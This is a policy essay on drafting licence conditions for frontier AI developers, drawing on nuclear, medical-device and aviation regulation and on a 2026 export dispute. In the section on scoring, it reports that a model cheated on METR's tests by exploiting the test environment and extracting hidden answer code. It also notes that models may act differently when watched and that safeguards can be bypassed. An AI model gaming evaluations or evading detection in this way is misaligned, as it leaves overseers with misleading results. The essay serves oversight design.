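ZTE's terms were far harsher than Anthropic's, but they were set out in a formal order, and ZTE knew which sanction it would face for violating them. The department could not easily have issued a similar order in June, because it had not accused Anthropic of breaking any export rule. But it could have put the undertakings in a signed agreement with an end date and a definition of breach.

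### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The September accord is a public pledge, even though a president signed it. Trump described it as morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies say they are committed to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required" and that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. None of the four steps commits the government to anything, so following them all does not protect a company from another letter like the one in June.

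At first the accord had no timetable. On 3 December officials met the signatories, and the White House announced some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for controls that keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
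- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

These dates make the pledge easier to check. On 1 January a journalist can ask Meta who its auditor is, and would learn something even from a refusal to answer. But a company can meet the deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything. The statement sets no penalty for missing a date, and the board meeting is only an aim. The companies also set their own minimum standards, so all six could comply while holding their models to quite different levels of safety.

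The dates may matter more if companies start to advertise their compliance. If a developer told business customers that an independent auditor monitored its models when it had not hired one, it would be making a specific false claim about a product. The FTC could act on such a claim much more easily than on a vague promise to be careful.

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, but no settlement has been announced. In October it sent both companies legal demands for information, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). At the start of that month, the agency had not said whether it had found a violation or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

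If the investigation ends in consent orders, breaking promises that are now voluntary could bring a penalty for each violation. The FTC's decision to cancel its order against Rytr does not rule this out. In that decision, the FTC objected to condemning a technology because someone might misuse it, but said it would continue to pursue companies that use AI to break the law. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the models themselves broke into other organizations' systems, so the FTC would not have to rely on how a customer might misuse them. It would still have to show that the companies deceived consumers or caused them substantial injury, which may be difficult because the main victims were other businesses.

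## How to write license conditions for frontier developers

The Eleventh Circuit threw out the order against LabMD because a judge could not tell from the words "reasonably designed" what the company had to do. A license condition can fail for the same reason. But an agency can write a condition before any dispute begins and use the same text for every developer, so it has a better chance of getting the wording right. Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft already write conditions for products that change after approval, and some of their methods would suit AI models.

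### The parts of a condition

Suppose Larkspur's license contains the sentence "The licensee shall take appropriate measures if the model develops dangerous cyber capabilities." Larkspur could try hard to comply and still face a fine, because an official would decide afterwards what "dangerous" and "appropriate" meant. A more useful condition has seven parts:

| Part | What it settles | What can go wrong if an official decides it case by case |
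|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event starts the duty | Larkspur releases an update without knowing that it needed a test |
| Measure | What the tester counts, and how | Two testers get different results from the same model |
| Threshold | How high a result is too high | A rival with the same result escapes the duty |
| Evidence | Who has to prove what | Officials act on a report that Larkspur has never seen |
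| Deadline | When each side must act | Larkspur loses revenue while it waits for an answer |
| Consequence | What follows a bad result or a breach | One company gets a warning and another a suspension |
| Procedure for change | How either side can alter the condition | The duty grows after Larkspur has built its model |

Discretion is most harmful when it applies to the measure. An official who can choose the test after seeing the results can pick one that Larkspur fails, so even an exact threshold means very little. Discretion over the procedure for change is almost as harmful, because an agency that can rewrite a condition at will can undo the other six parts. The agency can have more discretion over the consequence, as long as it publishes the range of possible consequences.

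Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic clearly stated its trigger (any transfer of the models to a foreign person) and the threat of penalties. But Anthropic had no published test to pass, and officials had no deadline for answering.

### Which changes need approval at a nuclear plant

Nuclear plant operators often replace equipment and rewrite procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets them make many of these changes without permission under section 50.59 of its regulations (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*). The rule starts from the plant's safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and analyzes the accidents it could have.

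An operator needs a license amendment if a change would alter the technical specifications in the license or meet any of eight criteria. Four apply if the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of a known type of accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. Another protects the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material. The last covers departures from the method of evaluation the operator used in its safety analysis.

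The operator applies the criteria itself, but it must write down why a change did not need approval. It must also send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months, so inspectors can check its reasoning.

A similar rule could help Larkspur, which updates its model every week. It might have to apply only if an update let the model solve more hacking tasks than the license allowed, gave the model a new kind of access to customers' computers, weakened a safeguard or changed the test method. If three of its 52 updates in a year did any of these things, Larkspur would apply three times and write 49 short evaluations.

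However, an AI agency should not copy the NRC's baseline. Section 50.59 treats the safety report as already including any changes the operator has made since the report was last updated, so the operator compares each new change with the current plant. If Larkspur could raise its score by two hacking tasks each week without asking the agency, the score could rise by 98 tasks in 49 weeks. Larkspur should therefore compare every update with the model the agency originally licensed.

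"More than a minimal increase" is also a standard, in Kaplow's sense, so operators can disagree about what it means. According to the NRC's proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the agency adopted the current criteria in 1999 because operators had applied the old ones inconsistently. Under the proposal, an operator could show that an increase is minimal by using numerical estimates of how often the reactor core would be damaged, or would release a large amount of radiation early in an accident. It could still rely on engineering judgment instead.

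The criterion on methods is probably the most useful one for AI. In 1997 NRC staff concluded that, to justify a change to a plant, an operator had to analyze the plant before and after the change with the same valid method. Otherwise an apparent improvement in safety might come only from switching methods.

The 2026 proposal would relax this criterion by letting an operator adopt a new method without separate approval if the NRC had approved the operator's program for checking that method. The NRC argues that computer models now improve too quickly for it to review each one, and that the change would particularly help new reactor designs with little operating data. AI tests also become outdated quickly, but a developer benefits from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, so an AI agency should be slower than the NRC to let developers choose their own methods.

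Neither change appears to have taken effect. The public could comment until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In October the NRC completed a separate rule on reusing data from government reactor projects and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the president's 2025 reform order (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

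Rules that rely on a company's own evaluations also need experienced inspectors. According to FedScoop, Bradley Crowell of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most senior staff and that interns and fellows would replace them. A new AI agency would begin with a similar shortage of experienced staff.

### Limits on what the agency can demand later

The NRC's backfit rule, section 50.109, limits when the agency can require a backfit, which is a change to a plant, or to the way an operator runs it, that results from a new rule or a new interpretation by NRC staff. Under eCFR's *Backfitting*, the NRC can normally require one only if a written analysis shows that it would substantially increase protection of the public or national security, and that the benefit justifies the cost to that plant.

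The analysis covers factors including the cost of downtime, added complexity and added work for the NRC. If an AI agency wanted Larkspur to add a second round of outside testing that delayed each release by a week, it would have to weigh a $20 million loss against the dangers the extra round was likely to catch.

The NRC doesn't have to consider cost in that way if a change is necessary to make a plant comply with existing requirements or to provide "adequate protection". The same is true if the agency is redefining adequate protection. This last exception is very broad, because the NRC can avoid the cost test by deciding to require a higher minimum. It still has to document its reasons and explain why the exception applies, but it may do this afterwards if the danger requires immediate action.

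If a version of the rule had applied to export controls, it would have given Anthropic some protection in June. The Commerce Department's new reading of remote access was the kind of reversal that a backfit rule covers. The department could have claimed an urgent security need and acted that evening, but it would then have had to give Anthropic a documented evaluation. Section 50.109 sets no deadline for these later evaluations, so an AI version should add one, perhaps five days.

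Two other parts of the rule are worth copying. If there are several ways to achieve adequate protection, the operator can ordinarily choose among them. Larkspur could then decide whether to meet a security requirement with a better filter or stricter checks on customers. The NRC also cannot withhold a licensing decision while it analyzes a backfit, which makes it harder for an official to use delay to get a concession.

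In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set stringent thresholds for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction is under way. The July 2026 proposal would set such thresholds for reactors that use certain pre-approved designs, but the general backfit rule was unchanged as of the version dated 17 July.

The NRC's final rule of 3 November also requires presiding officers to meet strict deadlines for completing hearings in contested licensing cases, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. The most complex cases usually follow an 18-month schedule. An AI agency should accept deadlines too, but much shorter ones, since many models would be out of date after 18 months.

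### Approving a medical device's updates in advance

A company that makes a significant change to a medical device normally needs another review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, a method designed for software that keeps changing. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

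In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it twice a year with scans from more hospitals. The plan might require each new version to find at least 92 percent of the strokes in a set of scans that the training team has never seen. If a version finds only 91 percent, the company cannot release it under the plan. To add tumor detection, the company needs another review, because the plan covers only strokes.

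A change control plan is more predictable than section 50.59 because the company and the agency agree on the test before the change exists. Nobody has to decide later whether an increase is "minimal". But the company must know in advance what it wants to change.

Larkspur could use a plan for weekly updates that correct errors, add languages or strengthen its filters. Each update would have to pass the same hacking test and a check that the old safeguards still worked. A plan would be less suitable for a new model trained with ten times as much computing power, because Larkspur could not reliably predict its abilities before training. The agency should review that model separately.

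### Special conditions for new aircraft designs

Aviation law has a procedure for designs that the rule-writers did not foresee. Under section 21.16 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for an aircraft if the existing rules are inadequate because of a "novel or unusual design feature". The conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The FAA publishes the conditions and usually invites comments, so other manufacturers can see what it would expect of a similar design.

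In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, because it had written its general rules for older types of battery. The design had to prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston, and another began to smoke during a flight in Japan. The FAA grounded the American 787 fleet until Boeing had redesigned the battery system.

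Boeing knew years in advance what result it had to achieve, but its evidence that it had done so was poor. It had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries failed before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it wrote an excellent condition but accepted weak evidence that a developer had met it.

Special conditions would help when a model had an ability that no existing test covered. If Larkspur's next model could run thousands of copies that planned attacks together, the agency could write a condition for that ability and apply the same condition to the next developer whose model had it. The condition would at first apply to one company, as the June letter did, but Larkspur would know before the release what it had to prove. The procedure is too slow for a danger that appears after release,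 so an AI agency would also need a power like the emergency order the FAA used to ground the 787 in 2013.

### One model with several scores

A fixed numerical threshold can look more predictable than it is. Suppose Larkspur's license bars it from releasing to the public any model with a time horizon above 16 hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimates.

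METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same setup (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports the results under three scoring rules. The last column shows how each would have affected a 16-hour limit:

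| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | Over the 16-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | No |
| Left out those attempts | 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 | Yes, but the range includes 16 |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. An official could have chosen the first to justify licensing Sol, or either of the others to justify stopping it.

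METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the tester wants to know how well a model does honest work. The rule is much less suitable for a test of hacking ability, because a model that breaks into the test environment has shown that it can hack. Such a model could get a lower score and, as a result, less strict license conditions. The agency should therefore choose a scoring rule that fits the danger being tested and write it into the license condition.

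Even without cheating, the estimates are imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The model would meet a 16-hour limit on the central estimate but exceed it on the upper one. The test is also least precise around that limit, because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*).

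The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can also change the score. METR believes that the prompts in it can affect how often a model cheats. Suppose Larkspur's model solves 15 of 100 hacking tasks with the agency's standard harness, but 30 with Larkspur's own harness, which lets the model keep notes during a long attack. If the limit is 20, the model exceeds it only with Larkspur's harness.

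A condition should specify the test, its version, the harness, the number of attempts and how cheating is treated. It should also include a rule for results close to the threshold. If a model solves 20 of 100 tasks, chance alone could easily move its score by about eight tasks in either direction. An agency could require a second set of tasks whenever the first result is that close to the threshold, and accept the combined score as final.

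The condition should also cover the tester's independence. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post on Sol. Such approval may be acceptable for a voluntary evaluation, but a licensing agency should receive the tester's full report at the same time as the developer does.

### Whether a fixed test soon becomes useless

Developers might train their models on a fixed test, or design filters that block only the kinds of tasks it contains. Models might also behave differently when they recognize a test, which would make a low score falsely reassuring. The Decoder quotes METR's warning that if future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry that they had learned to evade detection.

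A test can also become too easy. If every new model solves 95 of 100 tasks, the test can no longer show which one is more dangerous. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Witkin makes a more basic criticism in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR compares models with a small and biased sample of people, on software tasks that are often unrealistic. If he is right, specifying every detail of the test would make the result easier to predict but still misleading.

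These are good reasons to choose a test close to the feared harm and to replace it regularly. They are weaker reasons to leave the measure to an official's discretion, because the official would still need some test and could choose one that gave the answer they wanted. The agency can keep the tasks secret and publish the rest of the procedure. Developers would then know how the tester will score their models, but not which software flaws the models will have to exploit.

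When the agency introduces a new version of a test, it should run both versions on the same models. If models that solved 20 of the old tasks solve about 12 of the new ones, a threshold of 20 on the old test should become 12 on the new one. Otherwise, a harder test would relax the license condition and an easier one would tighten it.

A test of the model with its safeguards on should also take longer to become too easy, because even a very capable model can score zero if its safeguards hold. The agency would still need a separate test without safeguards to learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

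A fixed test will sometimes miss a real danger. The agency therefore needs a narrow power to act even when a model scores well, and each use of that power should require written reasons and an end date. Developers would lose some certainty, but a rule that forced officials to ignore a working attack would probably be abandoned after the first serious incident.

### Five conditions compared

The same seven parts work for other risks, though some are easier to measure. The figures in this table are invented:

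| Subject | Trigger | Measure and threshold | Deadline and consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model security | Before the developer stores a new model's weights | Outside attackers have 30 days to copy the weights and must fail | The developer repairs any weakness and repeats the test before storing them |
| Dangerous capabilities | Each fourfold increase in training computation, and before release | Score on a named version of a hidden test | Results within 7 days; a score above the limit restricts release |
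| Incident reporting | A safety employee has reasonable grounds to suspect unauthorized access by a model | Any access to an outside system, even without damage | First notice in 24 hours and a full report in 15 days; a daily fine if late |
| Internal deployment | The end of training for any model that outscores the developer's public models | Score on the same hidden test | Report within 14 days; closer monitoring if the score is above the limit |
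| Emergency suspension | A written finding of the harm that officials expect | The harm must be likely before a test can finish | Ends after five days unless a test supports it |

To secure models, Smith suggests access controls, programs to detect insider threats and hardware-level protection for the weights. An inspector can check whether each of these exists, but a developer could have all of them and still be vulnerable to theft. The attack test measures how well they work together. The agency would make this test a condition of the training license, because a thief could steal a model before anyone decided whether to release it.

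The hardest part of writing an incident-reporting condition is deciding when the reporting period starts. If it starts when the developer "determines" that an incident has occurred, a slow internal investigation can delay the report for weeks. Reasonable suspicion is a less exact trigger but harder to postpone. The first report could be brief, so that the developer would not have to choose between reporting late and guessing.

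License conditions are harder to write for internal deployment because a developer may use its best models for months before the public sees them. Anthropic has set itself a threshold, the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one year. It plans to have stronger security and monitoring by then, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The company said in August that it did not believe its models had reached this point.

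METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had apparently crossed its threshold. The pace may have increased between August and October, so Anthropic's statement may have been true when the company made it. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate of AI's share because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

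A license condition should not depend on that estimate. An agency could instead use the date a training run ends, which computer logs record. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If all three outscored the company's public models, the condition in the table would have required three reports by mid-November, and no one would have had to agree on how much faster research had become.

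Officials need the most discretion over emergency suspensions, because they may have to act before they have good evidence. A short time limit on the suspension makes this discretion more acceptable. Officials should also have to state what the developer must do to end the suspension, as they do under the FRONTIER Act.

### A sample condition for cyber capability

An agency could write the following condition into Larkspur's license. The figures are invented, and a real agency would have to test them on existing models first.

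1. Trigger. The licensee must arrange a test before general release and before any update outside its approved change plan. It must also arrange one when the licensee or the agency receives a working method of bypassing the model's safeguards.
2. Measure. An outside tester from the agency's published list uses Cyber Test version 3, a hidden set of 100 tasks that each require a working exploit for a real software flaw. The model gets one attempt at each task, with its safeguards on, in the agency's standard harness and in the most capable harness that the licensee offers customers. The higher score counts. If the model breaks into the test environment during a task, the tester counts that task as solved. In a bypass test, the tester uses the reported method and counts only tasks that no reference model can solve. The reference models are the public models that the agency listed when it granted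 the license.
3. Threshold. The model must solve fewer than 20 tasks before general release, and fewer than 10 in a bypass test. If the score is within eight tasks of the limit, the tester uses a second set of 100 tasks. The combined score is then final, and the limit doubles.
4. Evidence. The tester sends the complete report to the licensee and the agency at the same time. Neither may edit it.
5. Deadlines. The licensee and the agency must tell each other about a bypass method within 24 hours of receiving it. The tester reports within 72 hours of that notice, or within five days if a second set is necessary.
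6. Consequences. A model that reaches the limit before release may go only to approved defenders, such as companies that protect hospitals. If a released model reaches the limit in a bypass test, the licensee has 12 hours to disable the functions that the method exploits, or the whole model if it cannot separate them. The restriction ends when the model passes a retest. A late notice costs $1 million a day.
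7. Emergency. The agency may suspend the model before a test if it states in writing what harm it expects and why it cannot wait. The suspension ends after five days unless a test has put the model at or above the limit.
8. Changes. The agency may replace the test with 60 days' notice, after running both versions on the same models and converting the limits. It may tighten other parts only if it finds in writing that a substantial increase in protection justifies the cost. In an emergency, it may publish this finding up to five days later.

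The list of reference models stays fixed because, if it grew with every release, each developer could excuse a dangerous ability by pointing to the last company that had released a model with one.

### The events of June under the sample condition

Suppose this condition had applied to Fable 5, and officials received the Amazon researchers' report on 12 June. Anthropic would have known far more about its position:

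| Date | What Anthropic knew in June 2026 | What it would have known under the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, release | Testers had found no universal bypass, but there was no published pass mark | Fable 5's score, the release limit of 20 and the bypass limit of 10 |
| 12 June | It needed a license at once, and officials had given only verbal evidence | If officials ordered an emergency suspension, the harm they expected and an end date of 17 June |
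| 16 June | It was talking to officials, with no published test to pass | The result of the bypass test, unless the score was close to the limit |
| 30 June | Officials could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed | Which test results could lead to another restriction |

If Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same things, few or no tasks would have counted in the bypass test, so Fable 5 would have stayed on the market or returned by 17 June after an emergency suspension. At the $20 million a week used for Larkspur, a five-day suspension would cost about $14 million, and an 18-day suspension $51 million.

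If the government was right that the jailbreak was serious, the tester might have found 25 tasks that only Fable 5 could solve. Anthropic would then have had to disable the affected functions within 12 hours of the report. An outside tester would have checked whether Anthropic's new classifier blocked the researchers' technique. If it did, the restriction would have ended without further negotiation.

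The same limits would have applied to GPT-5.6, whose attempts to exploit the test environment would have raised its score. OpenAI might still have had to start with a small group of customers, but it would have known why. Anthropic could have seen that the government was using the same test for both companies.

The condition would not have addressed Lutnick's stated reason, which was that foreign military intelligence might use the models, because a hacking test measures a model's abilities and doesn't identify its users. Officials would need a separate condition on customers that lists barred users and sets a standard for checking identity. Developers would need time to build those checks before they could be penalized for errors.
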